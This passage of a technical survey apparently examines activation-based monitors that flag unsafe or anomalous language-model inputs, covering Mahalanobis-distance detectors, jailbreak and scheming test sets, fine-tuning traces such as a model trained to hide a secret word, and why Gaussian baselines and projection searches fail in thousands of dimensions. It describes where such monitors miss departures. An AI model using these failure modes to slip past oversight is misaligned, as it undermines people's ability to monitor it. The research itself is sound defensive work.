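| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3 | 64.7 |
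| False claims about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 |

Feng and colleagues report an average rise from 38.8% to 44.8%, including the familiar conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. Using distance helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with insecure code.

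Fitting the Gaussian required only safe examples, but most of the benefit depended indirectly on labels. When Feng and colleagues used activations from the original Gemma model, which had not been trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, the average rose only to 39.4%. The guard model's training had presumably made its last-token activations more sensitive to safety. A baseline from an ordinary language model might therefore reveal less.

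Feng and colleagues also plotted principal components of the activations of a larger guard model, Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Insecure code and conversations with deceptive tool use lay far from this line, yet the combined score caught only 3.2% of the insecure code. A plot can thus show a departure that a threshold misses. The score was probably also low because the guard model rated the code as safe.

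A harmless change, such as translation into another language, can move activations far enough from the baseline to be flagged. Feng and colleagues had 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%, a higher rate than for any of the harmful sets.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the baseline cut the false alarm rate to 7.6%, and the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. Even a few such points widen the fitted ellipsoid along the directions where Swahili differs from the rest. If they make up a fraction q of the baseline and lie D standard deviations away, the squared distance along their shared direction falls from D² to roughly D²/(1 + qD²). The squared distance of harmful Swahili conversations along that direction would shrink by the same factor. The benchmark includes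 no such conversations, so the test does not show whether the detector would still flag them.

The repair also required knowing that Swahili was the problem, which a distance cannot show. A view of the flagged activations might have shown it, because sorting the conversations along the view's main direction would have put the Swahili ones together at the far end.

### Harmful prompts and their wording

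The angle-based detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* needs only 200 safe prompts. It fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to the angles between their last-token activations and the first principal component, and treats a new prompt as anomalous if its angle is unusually large or small. In six versions of two small Qwen models, it separated 520 harmful prompts from 520 safe ones with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964. The paper chose the layer using the harmful test prompts, which makes these results slightly optimistic, but the AUROC of the best and worst layers differed by less than 0.08 in every model.

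Allowing for deviations on both sides was necessary because harmful prompts made a larger angle than safe ones in Qwen3.5 but a smaller one in Qwen2.5. Removing the models' ability to refuse requests changed the AUROC by at most 0.005, so the signal did not depend on refusal.

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of short instructions with very similar wording. Their angles varied by about 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for safe prompts. The paper gives the shared template as the most likely explanation for the tight cluster. The detector also separated AdvBench perfectly from 250 harmless prompts that sound aggressive. A detector of the AdvBench template would have achieved the same result, so this doesn't establish that the detector ignores harmless changes of tone.

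The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses entropy measurements from intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 8B to identify harmful prompts. It distinguished harmful prompts more easily from routine requests to an assistant than from harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as drug use in a story. On these measurements, the sensitive prompts were closer to the harmful ones than the routine requests were.

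Both detectors produce scores but do not search for a direction of departure. The angle detector uses a direction, but that direction is computed from the safe prompts alone and describes how they vary among themselves. With two reference directions, the angle detector did best when it kept only the ten largest principal components, whereas EleutherAI's detector lost accuracy when it kept only the largest. How much of the space to search therefore depends on the departure, which the researcher does not know beforehand. A shared template may well cause a large change in the main components, while a switch to Bob's rule may be more subtle.

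### Directions from differences of means

Once the inputs are sorted into two groups, subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's immediately gives a direction. *Activation Projection Explainer*, a guide to a program for viewing activations, describes a typical case. The inputs are decision problems, each with two prepared answers that follow rival theories of rational choice. The program runs each answer through Qwen3-32B and records the last token's activation, a vector of 5,120 numbers, at several layers. It then plots the activations using the difference between the two means as the first axis and the direction of greatest remaining variance as the second.

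According to the guide, principal components can entirely miss the distinction between the two kinds of answer. The mean difference may separate them perfectly while accounting for less than 1% of the variance. When labels exist, the mean difference would be a useful first axis for a tour.

A classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart better than chance even at layer 0, before the model has processed any context, because the answers tended to end in different tokens. The distance between the means grew from 0.4 at layer 0 to 144.7 at layer 63, which the guide interprets as a stronger distinction in later layers. Some of that growth probably came from the activation vectors getting longer, since the distance fell to 9.1 after the model's final normalisation put all the vectors on a similar scale.

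### Comparing two models on the same text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used a difference of means to find out what models had learned from fine-tuning. It studied 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had taught them false facts, bad medical or financial advice, a fondness for cats, or a secret word to hide. The paper's method ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, recorded the middle layer's activations, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

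These averages revealed the training objective even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the direction for one of the financial models into words, the top results included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding the direction for the cat-loving model to its activations made it bring cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

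This is strong evidence that a mean difference can be interpreted without labelled inputs or access to the training data. But the comparison is between two models given the same texts, so each text's topic, language and length cancel out in the subtraction. A benign baseline instead compares two sets of inputs to one model.

Suppose activations along some direction vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning moves each one by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a researcher runs the same 100 texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, the average difference has a standard error of 0.01, so the shift is ten times the standard error. If the researcher compares 100 benign prompts with 100 different prompts in a single model, the standard error is 0.14. A shift of 0.1 is smaller than that noise, and any difference in topic between the two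 sets of prompts adds to the noise.

The study therefore could not show how well the method works when harmless inputs change. Training on cake recipes with false details also left a readable trace, so a clear direction is not proof of harm. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting to a narrow subject, so fine-tuning on more varied data may leave a much weaker trace.

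### Searching for non-Gaussian directions without a baseline

Finding a direction without groups or a second model requires a search. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) used independent component analysis to search GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. For each layer, they collected a million activations at random positions in a general text corpus, whitened them with their own covariance, and looked for the least Gaussian directions without using labels.

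On raw GPT-2 activations, the standard search algorithm met its stopping rule in only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this number to 10 by scaling each activation to length 1, which limits the influence of a few very long ones, and by accepting a result once most of the directions had settled. The scaling would be risky in a comparison with a baseline because it erases any departure that changes only the length of the activations.

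The directions found by the search were much less Gaussian than random ones, and people could often interpret them by reading the text that produced the largest values. Some responded to particular words or phrase templates, others to syntax or the wider context. This is the closest thing to a large-scale test of projection pursuit on language models, and it suggests the search can find meaningful directions in spaces this large.

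The patterns found by searching for non-Gaussian directions all occur in ordinary text, so they are not departures from it. To find departures, a researcher could whiten a new sample with a benign baseline's mean and covariance, run the same search, and check which of the resulting directions look different in held-out benign activations. This search would probably find single words and stock phrases before anything as diffuse as harmful intent, because the least Gaussian directions in ordinary text tended to depend on the least context.

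## Are activations close enough to Gaussian for the comparison to hold?

A Gaussian reference predicts how often a benign activation will land at any given distance from the mean, in any direction. To test this prediction, a researcher has to project many benign activations onto a fixed direction and look at how the projections are distributed, which many published measurements of "Gaussian activations" do not do.

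### Rows, columns and pooled values

In a table of activations with one row per input and one column per coordinate, the reference distribution describes the columns and their weighted combinations. Some studies instead look at how the values within each row are distributed, and others pool all the values in the table.

These measurements can disagree. If a model returned the same vector for every input, the numbers in each row could follow a bell curve, yet no projection would vary. Pooling can also make Gaussian activations look non-Gaussian. Suppose the activations are exactly Gaussian with mean 0, and have a standard deviation of 1 in half of the coordinates and 3 in the other half. The pooled numbers have an excess kurtosis of 1.9, although every projection has an excess kurtosis of 0.

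### What the measurements show

In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) measured excess kurtosis across the entries of individual activation vectors. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, using the Muon optimiser, and recorded vectors for eight texts at two token positions. After the first block, the 768 entries of the residual stream had a median excess kurtosis of −0.12, close to the Gaussian value of 0. Inside that block, the 3,072 preactivations (the inputs to the nonlinear function) had an excess kurtosis between 29 and 79. The first block was an extreme case, since the median for preactivations over all twelve blocks was 0.5.

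Their theory explains the near-Gaussian rows. Muon and plain gradient descent do not favour any coordinate axis of the residual stream, which allows the numbers along a row to stay Gaussian as the network grows. Adam, another common optimiser, generally does not preserve this property. In either case, the result describes how a vector is oriented relative to the axes and gives little information about how activations vary from input to input.

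In *Expected Attention*, Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) judged by eye, from histograms of hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, that the values in a layer were roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. But a one-dimensional histogram of a layer's values cannot show whether every projection across inputs is Gaussian.

Their method also gave a more relevant, though indirect, test. An attention score depends on the projection of a query vector onto a key vector. Devoto and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the queries from the first 1,000 tokens of a 5,000-token text, and the attention scores they predicted from it correlated strongly with the observed ones. The Gaussian therefore described these projections well enough to rank the keys, but a good ranking could come mostly from the Gaussian's mean and does not require accurate tails.

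In *RDQ*, Singh (2026) applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each layer of LLaMA-3-8B. The test measures the largest gap between the data's cumulative distribution and a Gaussian's. The paper reports that 27 of 32 layers failed but lists six that passed, for a total of 33. It does not state which values went into each test, though the single result per layer suggests that Singh pooled them.

A failed test does not show how large the deviation is, because larger samples fail at smaller deviations. At the 5% level, a sample of 1,000 independent values fails if the largest gap exceeds about 0.043, while a sample of a million fails if it exceeds about 0.0014. One of Singh's examples, in which the values at layer 23 had two separate peaks, is more informative than the counts.

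Liu and Han measured how projections vary across inputs, which is the spread the reference has to describe. They projected each layer's activations onto 32,768 random directions and found that the projections were close to Gaussian. This is weak evidence that the activations themselves are Gaussian, because most projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian. Independent component analysis found directions with much less Gaussian projections than the random ones, and directions learned by sparse autoencoders fell in between.

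In GPT-2, one direction found by independent component analysis responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. Scores along it have a standard deviation of 1 after whitening, but "after" scored −22.4 in a sentence about homework and −22.7 in one about a puppy. Replacing "after" with "when" in the homework sentence changed the score to −1.0. Another direction responds to the language of video games, and a sentence about fighting a dragon scored 21.5 along it. A Gaussian variable lands more than six standard deviations from its mean about once in 500 million draws.

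In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a Gaussian sample averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39. The word "after" alone adds about 500 to this distance. A Gaussian reference therefore fits most directions well but fits worst in the directions that a search for unusual views is likely to choose. Liu and Han scaled every activation to length 1 before measuring, so the raw activations may have even heavier tails.

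### Massive activations

Large language models also have a few coordinates with enormous values, called massive activations. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, summarises earlier findings about them. The values can be thousands of times the median, and they occur in the same few coordinates on every input, mostly at the start token or a separator. They appear in the first few layers and then stay almost constant. Setting the largest few to zero makes the model's performance collapse.

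Researchers disagree about whether models need the outliers. Some regard them as a side effect of the architecture, because several changes shrink them with little harm to the model. To test this, Vemula trained small models with two residual streams, one for intermediate work and one that held only the answer. If the outliers arose because a single stream had to serve both purposes, the answer stream should have had none. It still developed one, smaller than in an ordinary model but concentrated on the start token.

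The size of the problem depends on the model. Vemula divided the average magnitude of the largest coordinate by that of the median coordinate. The ratio was 28.3 in an ordinary model with 290 million parameters, and normalising the vectors that attention compares reduced it to 6.8. In the ordinary model, the dominant coordinate was about as large at the start token as elsewhere, so leaving out that token would not have removed it.

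A massive activation can dominate Σ only if it varies across tokens. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at the start token of every 512-token text, and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 at all other tokens. If the baseline includes every token, this coordinate has a variance of about 1,950 and a standard deviation of about 44. That variance is about a third of the total if the other 4,095 coordinates each have a variance of 1. If ordinary tokens later shift by 5 along this coordinate, the shift is only 0.11 of the baseline standard deviation.

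A baseline that contains only final tokens excludes the start-token value. A value that is large but constant across all tokens changes μ but not Σ. But even small relative changes in a massive activation add a lot of variance. A coordinate with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 10, or 1% of the mean, has a variance of 100, as much as 100 coordinates with variance 1 combined.

### Why residual connections preserve outliers

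*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for heavy tails. Residual connections add each layer's output to a running total. Without them, only the layer's output passes on, and each of its coordinates is a weighted sum of many values.

Suppose those d values are independent, with equal variance and excess kurtosis γ. A sum with weights wᵢ, whose squares add up to 1, has excess kurtosis

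γ Σ wᵢ⁴

If the weights all have the same magnitude, each wᵢ⁴ is 1/d², so the result is γ/d, or about 0.012 when γ = 50 and d = 4,096. Mixing many independent values therefore produces nearly Gaussian coordinates.

A residual connection keeps the original value and adds the mixture to it. If the mixture is nearly Gaussian, independent of the original value, and has r times its variance, the sum has excess kurtosis

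γ / (1 + r)²

For r = 0.1, an excess kurtosis of 50 falls only to 41. Under the theorem, which combines such results, activations stay near-Gaussian if the network has no residual connections, starts from orthogonal weight matrices, and uses an optimiser that keeps them nearly orthogonal. The formula also implies that repeated additions of independent Gaussian noise would gradually dilute the outliers, so the growth of heavy tails during training must have some further cause.

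Ji and colleagues found heavy tails in 24-layer models with residual connections, even with an optimiser of the recommended type. A network without residual connections had an excess kurtosis of 0.26 at layer 16. The heavy tails seem to conflict with the near-Gaussian residual stream that Zhou and Bordelon found, but the two studies used different optimisers and measurements. Ji and colleagues used histograms of a layer's values, whereas Zhou and Bordelon standardised each vector separately and took tokens far from the start, where massive activations are less likely.

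Removing residual connections would not necessarily make the activations suitable for a Gaussian reference. Mixing coordinates with an orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects the data, so every projection still exists in a different direction. Each coordinate may look Gaussian while a combination of coordinates still has an excess kurtosis of 50, which a projection search can find.

### How a Gaussian cut-off goes wrong

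Part of the method works without a Gaussian baseline. Any distribution with finite variance has a μ and a Σ, and the closed-form plane still shows where the selected points have the largest squared distances relative to the baseline's variance. The Gaussian assumption matters when the researcher converts those distances into probabilities. A Gaussian value lies at least 5 standard deviations from its mean about once in 1.7 million draws, but values from other distributions with finite variance can do so in up to 4% of draws.

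The usual cut-off relies on the fact that squared Mahalanobis distances approximately follow a chi-squared distribution when the data are Gaussian. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Test for Assessing Multivariate Normality* (2019) uses the same fact. A chi-squared distribution describes the sum of squared standard Gaussian values, here one for each dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, its 97.5th percentile is 4,275, only 4% above the average of 4,096, so a small error in the assumed shape can have a large effect on the false-alarm rate.

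Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, confirmed in eighteen models that activations concentrate in a thin shell, as samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian do. The thickness of the shell matters for setting a cut-off. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and 4,096 equally variable coordinates, lengths vary by 1.1% of their average. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports a variation of 1.7% to 13.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, for the final tokens of 5,918 question-answer pairs. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that lengths vary widely even within groups of activations that point in similar directions. The 10th percentile of length was 19% to 28% below the group's average, and the 90th was 21% to 30% above it.

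These are lengths before whitening, so they only roughly indicate how much Mahalanobis distance varies. Suppose each whitened benign activation is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random factor, which makes some activations slightly longer than others but keeps the average squared distance at p. The table gives the percentage of benign activations that a chi-squared cut-off would then flag when the intended rate is 2.5%.

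| Standard deviation of the factor | 16 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 2.6 | 17 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 33 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 40 |

A 5% variation hardly matters with sixteen weather variables, but with 4,096 coordinates it makes the detector flag a third of all benign activations.

Outliers in the baseline can cause the opposite error. Fitting Σ to the baseline makes the average squared distance there about 4,096. If 1% of the baseline activations have squared distances around 50,000, the rest must average about 3,630. A typical activation among the rest could move 25 standard deviations in one direction, adding 625 to its squared distance, and remain below the cut-off of 4,275.

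### An ellipsoid around empty space

A baseline with several clusters causes a different problem. Suppose half of the benign prompts are in English and half in French, and along one direction their activations centre on −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 10.05.

A new activation at 0 is ten standard deviations from both clusters, in a gap where the baseline has no points. But it lies at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance along this direction is 0, less than that of almost any benign activation. With a cut-off of 3, the normal range runs from −30 to 30, which also includes points up to 20 standard deviations from the nearer cluster. The anomaly index would exclude all these points unless they also departed from the baseline in another direction.

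Clusters of this kind occur in language models. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, found thousands of regions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some were narrow and contained a single word (such as "in") across many contexts. Others covered a broad subject, such as films or emotions.

### Choosing a better reference

A researcher can check the fit before relying on it. *QAEncoder* (2024) tests variation across inputs by comparing the sorted squared distances of text embeddings with the corresponding chi-squared percentiles. Plotted against each other, the two should form a straight line if the embeddings are Gaussian. A formal multivariate test wrongly rejected Gaussian samples in 768 dimensions unless the samples were very large, so the paper tested each coordinate separately. Separate tests can miss a combination of coordinates that is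 far from Gaussian. For activations, the check should use benign examples that weren't used to fit the reference, because a fitted Gaussian matches its fitting data better than new data.

If outliers have inflated Σ, a robust covariance estimate can help. The minimum covariance determinant, a standard method, searches for the roughly half of the baseline that forms the most compact ellipsoid, then estimates μ and Σ from those points. In the start-token example, this would bring the standard deviation from 44 back to about 1, and a shift of 5 would be visible again.

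The subset needs more points than dimensions, or its covariance matrix has no inverse. For 4,096 coordinates, the baseline must therefore contain more than 8,192 activations, and a rule of thumb of five points per dimension would require about 20,500. A researcher who kept only 50 principal components would need 250 activations by the same rule, but would miss any departure in the discarded components.

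Robust estimation can also cause more false alarms. The word "after" is an outlier in GPT-2's activations, but it is normal English. Leaving such tokens out of the fit makes the ellipsoid narrower, so they fall even further outside it. If the baseline is 70% English and 30% French prompts, the robust fit may describe only the English ones.

Fitting a separate reference for each token position addresses the start-token problem more directly. For example, a baseline of final prompt tokens excludes the huge values at the beginning. Singh also left out the first eight tokens of each calibration text. However, per-position references need a baseline sample for each position, and they do not remove massive activations that also occur at separators or throughout the text.

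The false-alarm rate is the easiest part to correct. The researcher scores held-out benign activations and sets the cut-off from those scores, as Feng and colleagues did for their monitors. With 199 independent examples, using the fifth-highest score as the cut-off gives an expected false-alarm rate of 5/200, or 2.5%, whatever the shape of the distribution. The actual rate varies between held-out samples, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. With 1,999 examples and the fiftieth-highest score as the cut-off, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 points.

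An empirical cut-off corrects the false-positive rate, but it doesn't make the score better at detecting anomalies. In the example with English and French prompts, the activation in the gap still has a distance of 0, so no cut-off on Mahalanobis distance can separate it from benign activations. The guarantee on the false-positive rate also holds only for future inputs from the same benign population.

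If the tour plots held-out benign activations instead of the ellipse, with new activations in a different colour, a viewer would see new points where the baseline has none. The researcher could also score each new point by its distance to the nearest baseline points in that view. The same score in all 4,096 dimensions would be less useful, because variation in the other directions would hide a gap of this size.

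A mixture of local Gaussians can represent the gap in the reference itself. Shafran and colleagues gave each region k its own centre μₖ and covariance

Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

The ten columns of Wₖ describe the main ways in which activations vary within the region, and the diagonal matrix Ψ describes the remaining noise and is the same for all regions. The density of an activation x is the weighted sum of the local Gaussian densities:

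p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

where πₖ is the weight of region k. With one region for English and one for French, the activation in the gap is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre and has a very low density. In a tour, each region would have its own ellipse, with centre Pᵀμₖ and matrix PᵀCₖP.

Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to two layers of each model. With more regions, most of those in Gemma became narrow, while most in Llama stayed broad even in the largest mixture. In 5 of 8 comparisons, the mixtures were better than a strong method that uses labels at finding where a model represents a given variable. In most settings, moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model's output better than using sparse autoencoder features, typically scoring twice as high.

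These results suggest that the regions capture meaningful structure, but they do not show whether such a mixture can detect departures from a benign baseline. Fitting one also takes far more data than most baselines contain. With 1,000 regions and 4,096 coordinates, a mixture has about 45 million parameters for the centres and local directions alone, and Shafran and colleagues fitted each mixture to 100 million activations.

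They have released the fitted mixtures, so a researcher studying the same layers could use one to assign both the baseline and the new activations to regions and compare the counts. If a region holds 1 of 1,000 baseline activations but 50 of 1,000 new ones, reading the texts in that region may reveal what changed. Even an activation far from every region gets assigned to one, so the researcher should also compare each activation's distance from its region with the distances of benign activations assigned there.

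## What goes wrong when there are thousands of dimensions?

In thousands of dimensions, a random view shows almost nothing of a real departure, and a view found by computer search can show a large departure in pure noise. For example, suppose a researcher knows the exact mean and covariance of a Gaussian baseline in 4,096 dimensions and uses them to whiten 500 new activations. If nothing has changed, the whitened activations are pure noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction.

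### Random views show too little

Suppose instead that every new activation has moved five standard deviations along one direction. A view at an angle θ to that direction shows a shift of 5 cos θ standard deviations. For a random direction in p dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/√p, here 1/64, so the visible shift is about 0.08 standard deviations. An average over 500 activations has a standard error of 0.045, so a shift of 0.08 could easily be chance. Fewer than one random direction in 10³⁷ shows a shift of even one standard deviation.

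Random views hide shapes as well as shifts. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, even if the data have plenty of structure. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, proved that these conditions are necessary too. For two activations x and y drawn independently, they are

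‖x‖²/p → 1 and xᵀy/p → 0

as p grows. Nearly all activations must have about the same length, and nearly all pairs must be close to right angles. Activations that share a large mean fail the second condition until someone subtracts the mean.

Data whose 4,096 coordinates are coin flips, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, meet both conditions. Along any coordinate axis, the data form two tight clusters with an excess kurtosis of −2. A random direction mixes all the coordinates, and the excess kurtosis along it is only about −0.0015.

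If the lengths differ, Dümbgen and Zerial's theorem gives a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre and different widths. This mixture is also hard to distinguish from a single Gaussian by eye. When lengths vary by 10%, a typical view has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.12.

Elizabeth Meckes's *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives explicit bounds for fixed numbers of points and dimensions, and estimates how long someone trying random directions must wait for a non-Gaussian view. A standard inequality for spheres shows why the wait is long. Let F(u) be the average distance of whitened points from the centre along direction u. Moving u by a small distance changes F by at most that distance, and on a high-dimensional sphere a quantity that changes so slowly is nearly constant:

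P(|F(u) − F̄| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−(p − 1)ε²/2)

Here F̄ is the average of F over all directions. F is 0.80 for a standard Gaussian and 1 for two equal tight clusters. In 4,096 dimensions, the probability that F along a random direction differs from F̄ by 0.1 or more is below 3 in a billion. A grand tour showing one random view a second would take more than 12 years, on average, to reach such a view.

### Searched views show too much

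Diaconis and Freedman's theorem describes most projections of data that may have structure. A search picks out the most extreme projection, so its user needs to know what all the projections of pure noise can look like. Dümbgen and Zerial study the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a projected sample and its projected population. For n points in p dimensions, the expected gap is at most C/√n in a typical one-dimensional projection, for some constant C, and at most C√(p/n) in the worst one. The second bound is 64 times larger than the first when p is 4,096.

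Even the simplest search, which projects the 500 noise activations onto the direction of their average, has this problem. Each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of 1/√500, so the average has a length of about √(4096/500) ≈ 2.9. The projected sample therefore has a mean of about 2.9 and a standard deviation of about 1, although the underlying distribution has not shifted. With 50,000 activations, the spurious shift falls to about 0.29.

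If all the activations have moved by D, the shift in the searched sample is about √(D² + p/n). In fresh activations, which did not influence the choice of direction, the shift is D²/√(D² + p/n).

| True shift | Searched sample, n = 500 | Fresh data, n = 500 | Searched sample, n = 50,000 | Fresh data, n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.03 | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 5.76 | 4.34 | 5.01 | 4.99 |

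With 500 activations, a true shift of 1 looks almost the same as no shift, while a true shift of 5 clearly exceeds the noise. If the researcher must also estimate the baseline mean from 500 activations, noise alone produces a difference of about 4.0.

A search can also find a projection with almost any shape. Pires and Branco (2019) proved in *High dimensionality* that when p is at least n − 1, some projection of the data matches any chosen two-dimensional arrangement of the n points, apart from its scale and position. The one-dimensional version follows from counting equations. We assign the target 1 to 250 of the noise activations and −1 to the other 250, then look for a vector b whose products with the centred activations equal these targets. This gives 499 independent equations in 4,096 unknowns, so a solution always exists.

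The shortest solution has a length of about √(n/(p − n)) = 0.37. Rescaling it to length 1 puts the two groups at −2.7 and 2.7. Five hundred points of noise therefore project onto exactly two values, 5.4 standard deviations apart, and the researcher can choose in advance which point goes to which value. Fresh noise projected onto the same direction forms an ordinary bell curve around 0. Pires and Branco similarly found a projection of 400 face photographs, each with 10,304 pixels, that reproduced an arbitrary picture.

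*Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) describes the projections of Gaussian noise as the number of dimensions p and the number of samples n both grow. If p/n grows without limit, then for any distribution there is a projection that approximates it. If p/n settles at a positive value, projections can approximate some non-Gaussian distributions, but not all. If p/n falls to 0, every projection is close to Gaussian. These results are about which projections exist, so they hold for every projection index.

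Bickel and colleagues also showed that when a sample has fewer points (n) than dimensions (p), noise can be projected to look like any distribution whose mean square is at most p/n − 1, but not like one whose mean square exceeds (√(p/n) + 1)². For 500 activations, these limits are 7.2 and 14.9. The two spots at −2.7 and 2.7 have a mean square of 7.2, equal to the first limit.

Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, found the exact distance that noise can reach. With α = n/p, the largest Wasserstein distance between any one-dimensional projection of the noise and a standard Gaussian approaches

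W = 1/√α

which is 2.9 for 500 activations and 0.29 for 50,000. The first principal component of the sample reaches this limit. Its values look Gaussian, but their standard deviation is 1 + 1/√α, or 3.9 for 500 activations and 1.3 for 50,000. The direction of the sample mean reaches the limit as well, because a pure shift of 2.9 has a Wasserstein distance of 2.9. By this measure, then, an elaborate search of pure noise cannot do worse than a simple average.

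The Wasserstein distance captures little fine detail, but Montanari and Zhou proved a separate limit on the fine detail that noise can show. When n exceeds p, noise cannot collapse onto a few separate spots. In a two-dimensional view, it cannot fall along a smooth curve when n exceeds 2p, which is 8,192 here. A search through Gaussian noise therefore could not have produced a sharp curve in a view of 50,000 activations.

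### Distance no longer picks out the unusual points

To use the anomaly index, a researcher first selects the new points outside an ellipsoid and then searches for a view of them. In thousands of dimensions, the selection fails even if the researcher knows μ and Σ exactly. If the ellipsoid contains 99% of the baseline and every new activation is shifted by five standard deviations in one direction, about 96% of the shifted activations fall outside it in 4 dimensions, 77% in 16, 26% in 100 and 2% in 4,096.

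In the last case, the index would select about ten of the 500 activations, compared with five without the shift. The ten lie about 66 standard deviations from the mean, but the shift accounts for only five standard deviations of that distance. The rest is ordinary variation, slightly larger than usual. The direction of their average would be roughly 76° from the true one, so fresh activations would show a shift of only about 1.2 standard deviations along it. Averaging all 500 activations would give a direction within about 30° of the true one. The selection step therefore discards nearly all the evidence of a shift that affects most of the sample.

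Estimating the ellipsoid makes the problem worse. Pires and Branco considered data whitened with their own covariance, using only the dimensions in which the data vary. When p, the number of dimensions, is at least n − 1, each of the n whitened points is (n − 1)/√n from the mean and √(2(n − 1)) from every other point. For a baseline of 500 activations, these distances are 22.3 and 31.6 whatever the activations were, so the whitened baseline can't show any outliers or clusters.

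The effect fades slowly as the baseline grows. With 5,000 baseline activations, no baseline activation can have a distance above 70.7, and the typical distance is 64. Fresh activations from the same Gaussian have a distance of about 151, because the fitted covariance is far too narrow in some directions. Even with 50,000 baseline activations, the squared distance of fresh ones averages about 4,460, so the usual cut-off of 4,275 would flag about 96% of benign activations.

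Pires and Branco found the same trouble in published methods for detecting outliers. They applied five of them to measurements of 2,000 genes in 22 normal and 40 tumour samples. All five found outliers, but they agreed on only two samples. Pires and Branco then simulated 500 Gaussian data sets with the same group means and covariances and no true outliers. Each method was supposed to flag 2.5% of ordinary samples, or one or two of the 62. One method, ROBPCA, flagged a median of 6 normal and 12 tumour samples in the simulations, compared with 5 and 10 in the real data. When the simulations used only five genes, four of the methods came closer to the intended rate.

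### What an efficient search can reach

A misleading view may exist but be too hard for a computer to find. With 500 activations, though, a computer can find one quickly by solving a set of linear equations. A spurious shift is also easy to find in much larger samples. As long as n is below 2p, here 8,192, noise almost always has a direction in which every activation falls on the positive side of the baseline mean. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, point out that finding such a direction is a convex problem, so a computer can do it efficiently whenever one exists.

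Huang and colleagues' own theorem covers other shapes and any fixed ratio α. It characterizes exactly which distributions a Lipschitz algorithm can produce from Gaussian noise. In a Lipschitz algorithm, a small change in the data changes the chosen direction by at most a fixed multiple of that change, however many dimensions there are. Many gradient-based methods are Lipschitz.

The result is easiest to follow when only the size of each projected value matters, not its sign. Picture each activation's projected value as a particle that starts at 0 and moves at random for one unit of time. If every particle moves with volatility σ = 1, the final positions follow a standard Gaussian. An algorithm can speed particles up or slow them down depending on where they have been, within a budget:

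average of (σₜ − 1)² ≤ 1/α at every time t

With 50,000 activations, the budget is 0.082. Using it equally on all particles gives σ = 1.29, which reproduces the widened bell curve of the first principal component. Freezing a particle means setting its σ to 0, which uses 1 unit, so the algorithm can freeze at most 8.2% of the particles, or about 4,096. Simple algebra gives nearly the same number, because a direction in 4,096 dimensions can be perpendicular to any 4,095 chosen points. With 500 activations, the budget is 8.2, and the algorithm can freeze every particle at any position.

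Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, independently described the distributions that a related two-stage algorithm can reach in polynomial time. They expect that no efficient algorithm can do better, but have proved only that theirs does this well. When Huang and colleagues wrote, the full set of projections that exist, whether or not an algorithm can find them, was still unknown.

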